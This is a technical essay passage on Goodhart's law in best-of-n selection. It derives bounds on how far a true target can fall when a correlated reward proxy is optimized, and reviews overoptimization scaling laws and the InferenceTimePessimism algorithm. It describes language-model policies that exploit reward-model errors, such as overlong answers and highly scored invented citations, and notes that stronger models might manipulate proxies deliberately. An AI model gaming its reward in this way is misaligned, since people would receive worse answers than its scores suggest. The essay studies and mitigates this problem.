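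For Goodhart's law, the quantity of interest is the target value of the draw with the highest proxy value. Statisticians call this a concomitant, meaning a value paired with a ranked one. Khaledi and Kochar (2000), in *Stochastic Comparisons and Dependence among Concomitants of Order Statistics*, explain that concomitants typically come up when someone selects the individuals with the highest scores on one measure and wants to know how they do on another. Okolewski and Kaluszka (2008), in *Bounds for expectations of concomitants*, studied limits on the average of such values. Their *Bounds for Moments of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics With Application* (2010) deals with the maximum of several concomitants, which matters when a company shortlists answers by proxy and then has a person pick the best of them.

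The target gain g is the expected concomitant of the top-ranked draw, meaning the expected target value of the draw with the highest proxy value. Even if the correlation is unknown, the classical bound limits g from above and below, so with ten independent draws g lies between −2.06 and 2.06. A correlation of 0.9 with a normal proxy narrows this range to between 0.78 and 1.98.

### Limits for a normally distributed proxy

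To turn the condition r² + z²/c² > 1 into a limit on n, one needs the expected maximum of n draws from the proxy's distribution. For a standard normal distribution with density φ and cumulative distribution function Φ, *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral, which for the maximum is

z = n·∫ x·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹·φ(x) dx.

A table from the University of Washington lists values of z for small samples, including 1.163 for five draws and 1.267 for six. With r = 0.5, z²/c² must exceed 0.75. It is 1.353/1.778 = 0.76 for five draws and 1.606/2.273 = 0.71 for six, so the limit is five draws. For larger samples, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) found that (0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ accurately approximates z for n up to 100 million.

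For top-fraction selection, let t be the cutoff that a share q of a normal proxy exceeds. The proxy gain is φ(t)/q, and the condition becomes

φ(t)²/(q(1 − q)) > 1 − r².

The table gives the resulting limits, along with the number of draws at which the guaranteed gain is largest.

| Correlation r | Largest n with guaranteed improvement | n with the largest guaranteed gain | That gain, standard deviations | Smallest top fraction with guaranteed improvement |
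|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | none |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.18 | none |
| 0.7 | 11 | 3 | 0.39 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 21 | 5 | 0.54 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 57 | 8 | 0.80 | 3.9% |
| 0.95 | about 143 | 14 | 1.05 | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | about 1,070 | about 50 | 1.6 | 0.2% |

A company that cares about the guarantee should stop well before the limit. With r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.80 standard deviations at eight draws and almost zero at 57. WebGPT used 64 draws, and with a normal proxy, an improvement at that number is guaranteed only if the correlation is at least about 0.91.

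Top-fraction selection needs a higher correlation between proxy and target than best-of-2 does. If q is the fraction kept, the weights jump from 0 to 1/q at the cutoff, and their correlation with a normal proxy is at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, reached when q is one half. No top fraction therefore guarantees an improvement when the proxy-target correlation is below about 0.60. Best-of-2 weights rise smoothly with rank and have a correlation of 0.98 with the proxy, so best-of-2 needs a proxy-target correlation of only about 0.21.

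The condition for top-fraction selection is also the same for q and 1 − q. With r = 0.9, neither keeping the top 3% nor keeping the top 97% guarantees an improvement. The 3% of answers with the lowest scores might be excellent answers that the reward model scores too low, and discarding them would then lower the average rating. The possible damage is tiny in that case. If the company discards only the lowest 1%, the average rating can fall by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

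All these figures depend on the shape of the proxy's distribution. Balakrishnan, Buono and Longobardi give the expected maximum of n draws as n/(n + 1) for a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n for an exponential distribution with mean 1. When the proxy is standardized, a correlation of 0.9 allows 28 draws if its distribution is uniform, 57 if normal and 292 if exponential. An exponential proxy has a longer upper tail, so the best of many draws has a higher score. The divergence for a given number of draws is the same for all three because it depends only on ranks.

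The limits also apply only if the company measured the correlation among answers to the same question, because best-of-n compares only those. Suppose it pooled answers to many questions, and half of the variance in the scores comes from differences in average score between questions. Selection can't exploit that half, so the proxy gain is smaller by a factor of √2, while the divergence stays the same. If the scores are normal with the same spread within each question, the limit for r = 0.9 drops from 57 draws to 19.

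### Why the possible loss overtakes the gain

The lower bound on the target gain is the predicted gain, r·z, minus the largest possible loss, √(1 − r²)·√(c² − z²). These two terms grow at very different rates as n increases.

The top 1/n of a normal distribution begins roughly where e^(−u²/2) = 1/n, so the expected maximum of n draws grows like u = √(2 log n). Since c² is close to n/2 for large n, the possible loss grows like √(1 − r²)·√(n/2). Going from 100 draws to 10,000 multiplies the possible loss by about ten but raises the promised gain by only about half. The next table shows both for r = 0.9. Its last column gives the value of κ, the partial correlation between weight and target, at which the improvement would disappear.

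| Draws n | Promised gain r·z | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed gain | κ at which the gain is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.28 | 0.49 | 0.80 | none |
| 57 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 0.00 | about −1 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 2.86 | −0.60 | −0.79 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 9.64 | −6.72 | −0.30 |
| 10,000 | 3.47 | 30.77 | −27.31 | −0.11 |

The two terms correspond to the two divergences. Mroueh proves that if the proxy's tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, no policy can gain more than √(2·KL) standard deviations on the proxy. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n, so this bound also limits its gain to roughly √(2 log n). Mroueh adds that a better optimization algorithm can't raise the limit, because the limit comes from the reference distribution. The possible loss depends on the chi-squared divergence instead.

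Setting the two terms equal gives a rule of thumb for the limit, n ≈ 2z²/(1 − r²). Since z changes slowly, the limit is nearly proportional to 1/(1 − r²), where 1 − r² is the share of the target's variance that the proxy leaves unexplained. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the unexplained share by a factor of 9.5 but raises the limit by a factor of about 19, because z also increases.

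Even an excellent proxy leaves room for a very large loss under strong selection. Take r = 0.99 and keep only the top 0.01% of outcomes. For a normal proxy, z is 3.96, and c² is 1/0.0001 − 1 = 9,999. The bound is

0.99 × 3.96 − 0.141 × √(9,999 − 15.7) = 3.92 − 14.10 = −10.2.

The average target may thus fall by about 10 standard deviations. This is possible because a correlation of 0.99 leaves 2% of the target's variance unexplained. If the selected outcomes fall 14.1 standard deviations short of the straight-line prediction, they add 0.0001 × 14.1², or 0.02, to the variance of the residual, which is almost exactly the unexplained 2%. The possible loss would grow more slowly if the residual had lighter tails, but we can't infer that from the correlation.

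### Beyond the limit

Past 57 draws, a correlation of 0.9 no longer guarantees an improvement, but that alone is no reason to expect the target to fall. Just beyond the limit, the target falls only if κ is close to −1, which means the policy's excess weight must be almost exactly where the target is worse than predicted. With stronger selection, a weaker pattern is enough, and at 10,000 draws a κ of −0.11 cancels the whole gain.

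Outcomes can differ widely between cases with nearly the same correlation. In the five-answer example, where r is 0.904, the guarantee holds for up to 45 draws, and the average rating falls below its starting level at 48. These numbers are close because answer E makes the example close to a worst case. If the proxy and target have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the residual is independent of the proxy and κ is zero for every n. The target then gains r·z for any number of draws. For 1,000 draws, that gain is 2.9 standard deviations, compared with a guaranteed figure of −6.7.

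Experience with language models suggests that improvement often continues well past the guaranteed range. In OpenAI's summarization work, the target typically began to fall only at a KL divergence that best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach. Guaranteeing an improvement from best-of-60,000 with a normal proxy would require a correlation above 0.9997, and a learned reward model is unlikely to agree with human readers that closely.

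*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) examines a similar gap between theory and practice. Earlier theory found best-of-n to be suboptimal and open to reward hacking when n is large, and proposed a variant that penalizes answers the reference policy rarely gives. In experiments, however, plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better than the variant or needed fewer samples. Sriraman and Block attribute this partly to how the theory measured success. They replace the average target with the win rate, the probability that the selected answer beats an ordinary one, and measure the proxy's error by how often it ranks two ordinary answers wrongly. Under these definitions, best-of-n with a suitable n is optimal, though reward hacking is still possible if n is too large.

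That result depends on choosing n well, and a correlation measured on ordinary answers doesn't identify the best n. The company can find it by having people rate some of the answers that best-of-n selects at several values of n. Those ratings measure the target on the answers the optimized policy produces, so they can justify going past 57 draws or show that fewer would have been better.

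## Can the worst case actually occur?

The lower bound on the target gain is sharp. For any proxy, any correlation and any policy that has weights, some target has exactly that correlation with the proxy and a gain equal to the bound. With a correlation of 0.9 and a normal proxy, the bound is −0.60 standard deviations for best-of-100 and −27.3 for best-of-10,000, so even a fall of 27.3 standard deviations is possible.

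### A target that attains the bound

The derivation of the bound split the weight into w − 1 = zU + d, where d is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance c² − z². The Cauchy–Schwarz step loses nothing if the residual is a negative multiple of d. Since the residual must have variance 1 − r², only one multiple is possible, and the worst target is

V* = rU − k·d, with k = √(1 − r²)/√(c² − z²).

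This target meets all the requirements. U and d both have mean 0, so V* does too. They are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to r² + k²(c² − z²) = r² + (1 − r²) = 1. The correlation with the proxy is the average of U·V*, which is r because d contributes nothing. Finally, the average of w·d is the variance of d, so the target gain is

r·z − k·(c² − z²) = r·z − √(1 − r²)·√(c² − z²),

which is the lower bound. With a plus sign in front of k·d, the target attains the upper bound instead.

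*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reaches the same function with Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint on the target. For a target with mean 0 and variance 1, its worst-case reward is

(w − λ₁U − λ₂)/(2λ₃).

The multipliers are λ₁ = z + r/k for the correlation, λ₂ = 1 for the mean, and λ₃ = −1/(2k) for the variance. Substituting them gives rU − k·d.

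Under best-of-n the weight depends only on the proxy, so V* is a function of the proxy alone. For a normal proxy, r = 0.9 and n = 100, it takes these values:

| Proxy U | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst target V* | −2.07 | −1.00 | 0.07 | 1.13 | 1.52 | −0.86 | −2.55 | −2.70 |

This target follows the proxy closely for most answers. It falls sharply only at the highest proxy scores, and nearly all of the highest-scoring 1% of answers are worse than average. Best-of-100 selects an answer from that 1% about 63% of the time.

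### A rare region is enough

A much simpler target produces nearly as bad a result as V*, which seems contrived because it depends on the policy's weights. Suppose the proxy and target are equal and follow a standard normal distribution, except in a region of probability 0.001 where the proxy is 4 and the target is −10. This region might contain answers with convincing but invented citations, which the reward model scores highly and careful readers hate.

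The correlation is still about 0.91. The region lowers the average product of proxy and target by only 0.04, and it adds 0.1 to the target's variance. Now keep only the outcomes with a proxy of 4 or more. A standard normal variable gets that high about 3 times in 100,000, so 97% of the selected outcomes come from the bad region. Their average target is

0.97 × (−10) + 0.03 × 4.2 ≈ −9.6.

The target falls by 9.1 standard deviations, and the bound for this selection is a fall of 9.3. The partial correlation κ between weight and target is −0.98, even though the example's only special feature is one rare kind of answer that the proxy badly overrates.

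### How a quadratic proves a bound

A general method gives both a sharp bound and its worst case. It bounds an average from below using a function that never exceeds the quantity of interest and whose average is known. If only the mean and variance are known, that function must be a quadratic.

The classic example is Herbert Scarf's inventory problem of 1958. Suppose a shop stocks 130 loaves, and daily demand x has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. Sales are x or 130, whichever is smaller. Consider the quadratic

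130 − (x − 180)²/200.

The quadratic 130 − (x − 180)²/200 never exceeds 130. It also never exceeds x, because x minus the quadratic equals (x − 80)²/200. Average sales are therefore at least the quadratic's average, which is 130 − (40² + 80²)/200 = 90 loaves.

The quadratic equals sales at only two points, x = 80 and x = 180, so average sales can be exactly 90 only if demand is always one of these two values. For the mean to be 100, demand must then be 80 on 80% of days and 180 on 20%. That distribution also has the right standard deviation, so 90 is the best possible bound. The same mathematics limits the price of a stock option, and *On some semi-parametric estimates for European option prices* (2023) gives an elementary proof of Scarf's result in which these two-valued distributions appear naturally.

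In *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, Bertsimas and Popescu (1999) set out the general theory for bounds on probabilities. Finding the worst distribution is an optimization problem, and finding the best polynomial is its dual. Any valid polynomial proves a bound. If the known moments aren't at the edge of what is possible, the best polynomial proves the sharp bound. When the best polynomial exists, some worst distribution puts all its probability on the points where the polynomial touches the quantity of interest. Bertsimas and Popescu trace this use of duality to Isii and Karlin, who arrived at it independently in 1960. The short proof of Cantelli's inequality uses this duality, with a quadratic that lies above the quantity instead of below.

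For proxies, the quantity of interest is w·V. Take one outcome, with its known weight and proxy, and let v be any value that the target might have there. Then

w·v = (1 + (z + r/k)U)·v − (v² + V*²)/(2k) + (v − V*)²/(2k).

The last term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a quadratic in v that lies below w·v and touches it only at v = V*. The average of this quadratic depends only on the known moments and equals r·z − (1 − r²)/k, the lower bound again.

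The dropped term also measures how far a real target is from the worst case. The actual gain exceeds the bound by the average of (V − V*)², divided by 2k. So only V* attains the bound, and the gain is near the bound only when V is close to V* on average.

### If the target has a known range

Ratings usually have a lowest and a highest possible value. The same argument applies with v confined to that range. The worst-case target has the same form but is cut off at both ends of the range, with the constants adjusted so that the mean, variance and correlation still have their required values.

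With moderate selection, limiting the target to a rating scale hardly changes the bound, provided the scale extends three standard deviations from the mean. The worst target, V*, for best-of-100 stays within that range for all but 0.2% of ordinary answers. For best-of-10,000, V* would need values more than 50 standard deviations below the mean. A scale that ends at −3 rules out those values and improves the guarantee from −27 to −3.

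That is still a poor guarantee, and a target can actually fall that far. Suppose the target equals a normally distributed proxy, except that the 0.6% of answers with the highest proxy scores all have the lowest possible target rating, −3. The correlation is 0.90, but best-of-1,000 returns one of those answers more than 99% of the time.

A known range helps most with outcomes that the reference policy never produces. If these make up 1% of the optimized policy's outcomes, a floor of −3 means they contribute no less than −0.03 to the average.

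Restricting the range can make a moment problem much harder. Bertsimas and Popescu show that with many variables and known second moments, the best bound on a probability is NP-hard to compute if the variables can't be negative, so no efficient method is likely to exist. The proxy problem avoids this difficulty because the distribution of the proxy and the weights is known and only the target is unknown.

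### A new worst case for every n

For each number of draws n, some target attains the bound, but the target is different for each n. The possible loss grows like √n. For large n, V* drops by about √(1 − r²)·√(2n) in roughly the top 1/n of outcomes, and this drop uses up all of the variance that the proxy leaves unexplained. A target that was equally bad for best-of-100, best-of-10,000 and best-of-1,000,000 would need three times that much variance.

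So if the proxy and target stay fixed while n increases, the loss must eventually grow more slowly than √n. The proof is short. No outcome's weight under best-of-n exceeds n. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so for any cutoff K,

g² ≤ avg[w·V²] ≤ K² + n·avg[V², counted only where |V| > K].

Outcomes with |V| at most K contribute at most K² because the weights average 1, and the others have weights of at most n. If we divide by n and let n grow, the first term vanishes, and the second can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a large K, because V has finite variance. Therefore g/√n tends to zero.

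*On the asymptotic behavior of the expectation of the maximum* (Correa and Romero, 2021) recounts Downey's 1990 proof that the expected maximum of n independent draws from a fixed distribution with a finite mean grows more slowly than n. Applying this theorem to V² gives another proof of the result. How much more slowly the loss grows depends on how heavy the tails of the errors are.

The rare-region example shows how different a fixed pair can be from the bound. The gains below are in standard deviations of the target.

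| Draws n | Contests won by the bad region | Actual target gain | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 1.28 | 0.83 |
| 34 | 3% | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| 250 | 22% | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| 3,500 | 87% | −7.8 | −10.2 |
| 100,000 | 4% | 3.6 | −90 |

The target improves until about 34 draws, then falls, returning to its starting value at 250 draws and coming fairly close to the bound at 3,500 draws. With 100,000 draws, some answer outside the region usually scores above 4, and the target recovers because such answers are as good as their scores indicate.

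For a company this is limited comfort. It selects at one particular n, and at that n the correlation can't exclude the worst target.

Failures are also rare, which the averages don't show. At 34 draws, 97% of the selected answers are fine, and the other 3% account for the whole shortfall. Correa, Mallmann-Trenn and Romero (2025), in *Tight Asymptotics of Extreme Order Statistics*, saw a similar pattern when they simulated the ratio between the largest and second-largest of n draws. The average ratio grew quickly with n, but in 99% of trials the ratio stayed about the same.

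### Measured curves

One objection is that real targets aren't built to defeat a selection rule. Liu, Sun and Zheng partly agree. They write that worst-case rewards may be implausible and that a policy trained against them may be too cautious, and they offer a variant that considers only targets made up of known features, such as commute time and acceleration in the traffic simulator.

Experiments with language models give some idea of how real proxies behave. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a gold model with 6 billion parameters as the target and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgments. It rescaled the gold score to mean 0 and variance 1 under the initial policy, so its results are in the same units as the bound. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

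α·√KL − β·KL,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises, peaks where √KL = α/(2β), and then falls. The paper chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores fell less. For reinforcement learning, log √KL replaces √KL inside the loss term, which becomes β·√KL·log √KL.

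The paper explains the two terms with two kinds of Goodhart effect. If the proxy were the target plus independent normal noise, selection would partly reward noise, and the target would gain less than the proxy. This is regressional Goodhart, which corresponds to κ = 0 and a gain of r·z. It can't explain the fall, because r·z increases as long as the proxy does. The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, which means κ is negative in the notation used here.

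κ doesn't have to be very negative. Because KL grows with log n, the fitted loss term grows by a factor of 1.7 between 1,000 and 60,000 draws, while the largest possible loss grows by a factor of nearly 8. With a correlation of 0.9 and a normal proxy, the largest possible loss at 60,000 draws is about 75 standard deviations. If the target ended up two standard deviations below r·z, κ would be only about −0.03. Real proxies in these experiments were therefore far from the worst case, but they still got worse with enough optimization.

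Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference data, and measured success by win rates as judged by GPT-4. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length, a well-known weakness of such training, did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

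The newest curves are from *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 draws for each of 128 prompts. As the number of comparisons M in the proxy's training data increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly like √(log M). This formula explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, though log M fit almost as well.

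Their explanation is about as far from a worst case as possible. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed gold score, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Nothing is known about the rest, so the optimal strategy is to pick the best of about 2M normal draws, which gains roughly √(2·log 2M) standard deviations. If the proxy is the expected gold score given the comparisons, further optimization neither helps nor hurts. By contrast, the bound allows a loss of 24 standard deviations at 8,192 draws, even with a normal proxy whose correlation with the gold score is 0.9.

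However, the good fit doesn't show that any given n is safe. Aouad and colleagues measured the gain at the best n for each proxy, and they used the gold scores to find that n. A company with only a correlation doesn't have those scores.

### Why search finds the errors

The objection also relies on the proxy's errors being unrelated to the policy. But the policy selects for outcomes with high proxy values, and an outcome can have a high proxy value because the proxy overestimates the target.

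Reversing all signs in the rare-region example gives the region a proxy of −4 and a target of 10, and leaves the correlation unchanged. Selecting outcomes with a proxy of 4 or more now gives an average target of 4.2 instead of −9.6, because the selection excludes the region. Correlation does not distinguish overrating from underrating, but optimizing the proxy selects for overrated outcomes and against underrated ones.

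Such errors can arise without anyone designing them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that in related experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better. It also warns that its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that its curves may not hold for models that can. The 2026 curves don't settle that question, because they come from reweighting samples of a model with 4 billion parameters.

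Under strong selection, a small amount of this kind of error is enough to cancel the gain. With r = 0.9 and a normal proxy, if the company keeps the top 0.01% of answers, the policy's excess weight has to account for only 0.7% of the residual's variance. Removing that part of the residual would raise the correlation from 0.900 to 0.901.

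## Does a small mean squared error secure a near-optimal result?

A policy can improve on the reference and still fall far short of what was possible. Suppose one ordinary answer in a hundred contains an insight that human readers value highly but the reward model can't detect. With normally distributed scores, the correlation between score and rating can still be 0.9 if the insightful answers have ratings averaging 4.34 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-57 then raises the average rating by 2.07 standard deviations, without any reward hacking, but the answer it selects contains the insight only 1% of the time, and that stays true however many answers the company draws. A policy that always returned an insightful answer would raise the average rating by 4.34 standard deviations, so best-of-57 has a regret of 2.27 against that policy.

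Work on regret usually starts from the mean squared error between proxy and target, which is closely related to the correlation but demands more.

### From error to correlation and back

A small mean squared error implies a high correlation. Write σ² for the target's variance. Of all straight-line predictions of the target from the proxy, the best has a mean squared error of (1 − r²)·σ². Taking the proxy itself as the prediction is one such line, with slope 1 and intercept 0, so its error can't be smaller. Therefore

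r² ≥ 1 − (mean squared error)/σ².

In the five-answer example, the mean squared error is 0.25 and σ² is 1.29, so r² is at least 0.806. Its actual value is 0.817. A mean squared error below σ² also guarantees a positive correlation, because the error is at least the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance.

A high correlation doesn't imply a small error, because adding a constant offset to the proxy or multiplying it by a positive constant leaves the correlation unchanged. Sriraman and Block give the example of a proxy that equals the target multiplied by a positive constant k. Its mean squared error is (k − 1)² times the target's mean square, so the error has no upper limit. Reward models trained on human comparisons are prone to offsets. In the usual training model, the probability that a reader prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores,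 so one can't tell from the data whether all the scores are too high.

A company that knows the correlation and the mean and variance of its ratings can fix this by rescaling each score to the mean rating plus r·σ·U, where U is the standardized score. The ranking stays the same, and the mean squared error becomes exactly (1 − r²)·σ². For r = 0.9, the root mean square error is 0.436 times the target's standard deviation. Results about squared error then apply to the rescaled scores.

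### A limit for every method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how small the regret can be when only the squared error is known. They consider one question at a time. A method may draw answers from the reference policy and use their proxy scores and reference probabilities, but it has no access to the target. Let ε² be the mean squared error under the reference distribution and C the coverage of the comparison policy.

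By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average gap between proxy and target under a policy with coverage C is at most √C·ε. The proxy may therefore undervalue an excellent policy by that much. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can get around this. For every method and every C from 16 up to the largest coverage that any policy has, there are a target, a proxy with mean squared error at most ε² and a comparison policy with coverage at most C for which

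regret ≥ ¼·√(C·ε²).

In the proof, the proxy is zero for every answer, so it gives the method no information. After the method picks a policy, an adversary chooses a target proportional to the difference between the comparison policy's weights and the method's weights, scaled to have mean square ε². The regret is then ε times the root mean square of that difference, so the adversary only needs a comparison policy whose weights are far from the method's. If the method selected strongly, with coverage above C/8, the adversary compares it with the reference policy, and the method's policy is worse than the reference. If it selected weakly, the adversary compares it with a policy that often returns the rarest answer, and the method has missed a large improvement.

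The same argument works for any proxy that ignores some feature of the answers, not just for one that is always zero, which nobody would optimize. The adversary compares the method with a policy whose answers have the same scores but differ in that feature, like the insightful answers above. The argument also requires that the adversary's target can take any value, which is a more serious restriction than the choice of proxy. In their other theorems, Huang and colleagues assume ratings between 0 and some maximum R. On such a scale the regret never exceeds R, so the limit can't hold once ¼·√(C·ε²) exceeds R.

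### What best-of-n can guarantee

The regret of any policy is the sum of three parts:

- the amount by which the proxy undervalues the comparison policy,
- the comparison policy's lead in average proxy score,
- the amount by which the proxy overvalues the policy in use.

For best-of-n, the last part is at most √n·ε, because no weight exceeds n. To bound the comparison policy's lead in proxy score, Huang and colleagues consider imitating that policy with the same n draws, going through them and accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight under the comparison policy. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring draw, so its proxy score is at least as high as the imitation's. The imitation fails mainly on answers whose weight is above roughly n, which hold at most a share C/n of the comparison policy's probability, and each failure lowers the score by at most R.

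Their theorem combines these steps. Writing ≲ for "at most a constant times",

regret ≲ R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²),

provided n is at least a constant times C·log(R/ε). More draws make it likelier that the batch contains an answer as good as the comparison policy's, so the first term falls. The second term grows because more draws also turn up more of the proxy's errors. The two balance when n is about (R·C·log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order

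(R·C·ε²·log(R/ε))^(1/3).

The error ε appears here as ε^(2/3), but as ε in the limit that applies to every method. The table shows the difference for R = 1 and C = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Root mean square error ε | General limit, √C·ε | Best-of-n at its best n | That n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | 0.022 | 464 |

Making the proxy ten times more accurate improves the general limit tenfold, but the best-of-n guarantee improves by a factor of only 4.6.

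A better proof wouldn't improve the guarantee for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues show that for every n there is a problem with bounded coverage on which the method has a regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. When n is small, the method misses the good answers on some problems, and when n is large, it picks answers that the proxy overrates on others. The hard problem may be different for each n, so a company that could measure the target might still find a good n for its own case. But it can't get a better guarantee if it chooses n using only ε and C.

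Best-of-n does better if the comparison policy has no very large weights. Let C∞ be its largest weight, which Huang and colleagues call uniform coverage. For n of at least C∞,

regret ≲ R·exp(−n/C∞) + √(n·ε²).

The first term now falls exponentially, so n only needs to be about C∞·log(R/ε). The regret is then of order √(C∞·ε²·log(R/ε)), which is again linear in ε apart from the logarithmic factor.

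However, C∞ can be much larger than C. For example, a policy might act like the reference 99% of the time and otherwise return one particular answer that the reference gives once in a million draws. Its coverage is about 101, but its largest weight is about 10,000. The uniform guarantee for competing with this policy is therefore about ten times weaker than √C·ε.

### InferenceTimePessimism, step by step

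In best-of-n, the number of draws determines both how widely the method searches and how strongly it selects. Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the two. The company chooses a number β to control the strength of selection, and the algorithm aims for the weights

w = max(0, (proxy − λ)/β),

where the cutoff λ makes the average weight 1. Answers below the cutoff have weight zero, and above it the weight rises in a straight line with the score. No other policy has a higher value of the average proxy minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence. The algorithm approximates this policy in four steps:

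1. It draws N answers from the reference policy and scores them.
2. It sorts the scores and finds the cutoff λ at which the weights of these N answers average 1.
3. It computes the largest weight that any answer could have, M = (R − λ)/β.
4. It goes through a fresh batch of N answers and accepts each with probability w/M. It returns the first one it accepts, or one more ordinary draw if it accepts none.

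The intended weights are easy to calculate for the five answers used earlier. Answer D has the highest rating, 4, while answer E has the highest score but a rating of 0.

| β | Cutoff λ | Weight of C | Weight of D | Weight of E | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.29 | 2.29 | 3.29 | 3.40 |
| 0.3 | 2.94 | 0.20 | 3.53 | 6.86 | 3.68 |
| 0.1 | 3.65 | 0 | 3.46 | 13.5 | 3.46 |
| 0.01 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

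With β = 0.3 the average rating is 3.68, slightly above the 3.60 that best-of-n reaches at its peak, n = 7. Extra draws only bring the algorithm closer to the intended weights, so its rating stays near 3.68, while best-of-n falls to 2.10 by n = 64. The method still needs tuning, because with β = 0.01 it always returns E (last row).

The chi-squared penalty limits the effect of a squared error even on rare answers. An answer with reference probability p can be overrated by at most ε/√p. Moving probability s onto it raises the average proxy by at most s·ε/√p through this error and raises the penalty by about β·s²/(2p). Beyond s = ε·√p/β, the penalty grows faster than the gain from the error. At that point the error contributes ε²/β to the average proxy, an amount that doesn't depend on p. A KL penalty adds only about β·s·log(s/p). For a rare enough answer, ε/√p is far larger than β·log(1/p),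 so the penalty no longer restrains the policy. Huang and colleagues note that a KL penalty can fail to achieve their guarantee for every choice of β.

Soft best-of-n picks one of n draws at random, with odds that grow exponentially with the score, as the weights do under a KL penalty. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that soft best-of-n reduces overoptimization compared with plain best-of-n, especially when the proxy is poor. Their regret analysis uses a family of error measures that ranges from the mean squared error to the largest squared error on any answer.

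### The matching guarantee

The guarantee for the intended weights follows from the three parts of the regret. Let Ĉ be the coverage of the policy that the algorithm aims for. Because this policy maximizes the penalized proxy, the comparison policy's lead in average proxy is at most (β/2)(C − Ĉ). Therefore

regret ≤ √C·ε + (β/2)(C − Ĉ) + √Ĉ·ε.

The last term is at most (β/2)·Ĉ + ε²/(2β), since a product never exceeds half the sum of the two squares. The unknown Ĉ cancels, leaving

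regret ≤ √C·ε + βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

Setting β to its best value, ε/√C, makes the right side 2·√C·ε, eight times the lower limit for every method. Huang and colleagues prove the same bound, up to constants, for the algorithm itself, as long as N is at least about R/β times a logarithm. At that β, this means roughly R·√C/ε draws, or about 316 and 3,160 for the two rows of the earlier table. Best-of-n reaches its weaker guarantee with fewer draws, but any method that matches the limit needs on the order of 1/ε draws, so the extra draws are largely unavoidable.

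Unlike best-of-n, the algorithm keeps its guarantee as N grows. Its actual performance can still decline with more draws, but not below the guaranteed level.

For a company with a correlation of 0.9, this guarantee is weak. A policy with coverage C can beat the reference by at most √(C − 1) standard deviations, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. With C = 100, the company's regret is therefore at most 9.95 even if it leaves its model unchanged. InferenceTimePessimism lowers this bound only to 8.7, or to 2.8 if the correlation is 0.99. If the correlation is below about 0.87, the guarantee is worse than the bound for leaving the model unchanged. Even a small error secures a near-optimal result only relative to policies that the reference covers well.

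To choose the best β, a company also needs ε and C, which it may not know. Huang and colleagues still count this as progress, because best-of-n can't reach the limit even when both values are known.

### Tests on language models

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry questions (from MMLU), and harder competition problems (MATH). The reference policies were language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The proxies were four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, and the target was whether the final answer was correct. For each question, they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew smaller batches from them.

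The table gives some of their results as percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single ordinary answer. Best-of-n used 8,192 draws, and InferenceTimePessimism used at most that many, with the best β.

| Reference model and task | Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST (1.4 billion) | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | ARMO (8 billion) | +12.4 | +13.1 |
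| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | OASST | +4.2 | −12.1 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ARMO | +53.2 | +63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | OASST | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | ARMO | +91.4 | +102.1 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n often did worse than no selection, and InferenceTimePessimism mostly prevented this. InferenceTimePessimism matched or beat best-of-n in 21 of the 22 comparisons with the two smallest reward models, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-n did better in 7 of 11 comparisons. These results somewhat favor InferenceTimePessimism because the researchers tuned β but kept n at 8,192.

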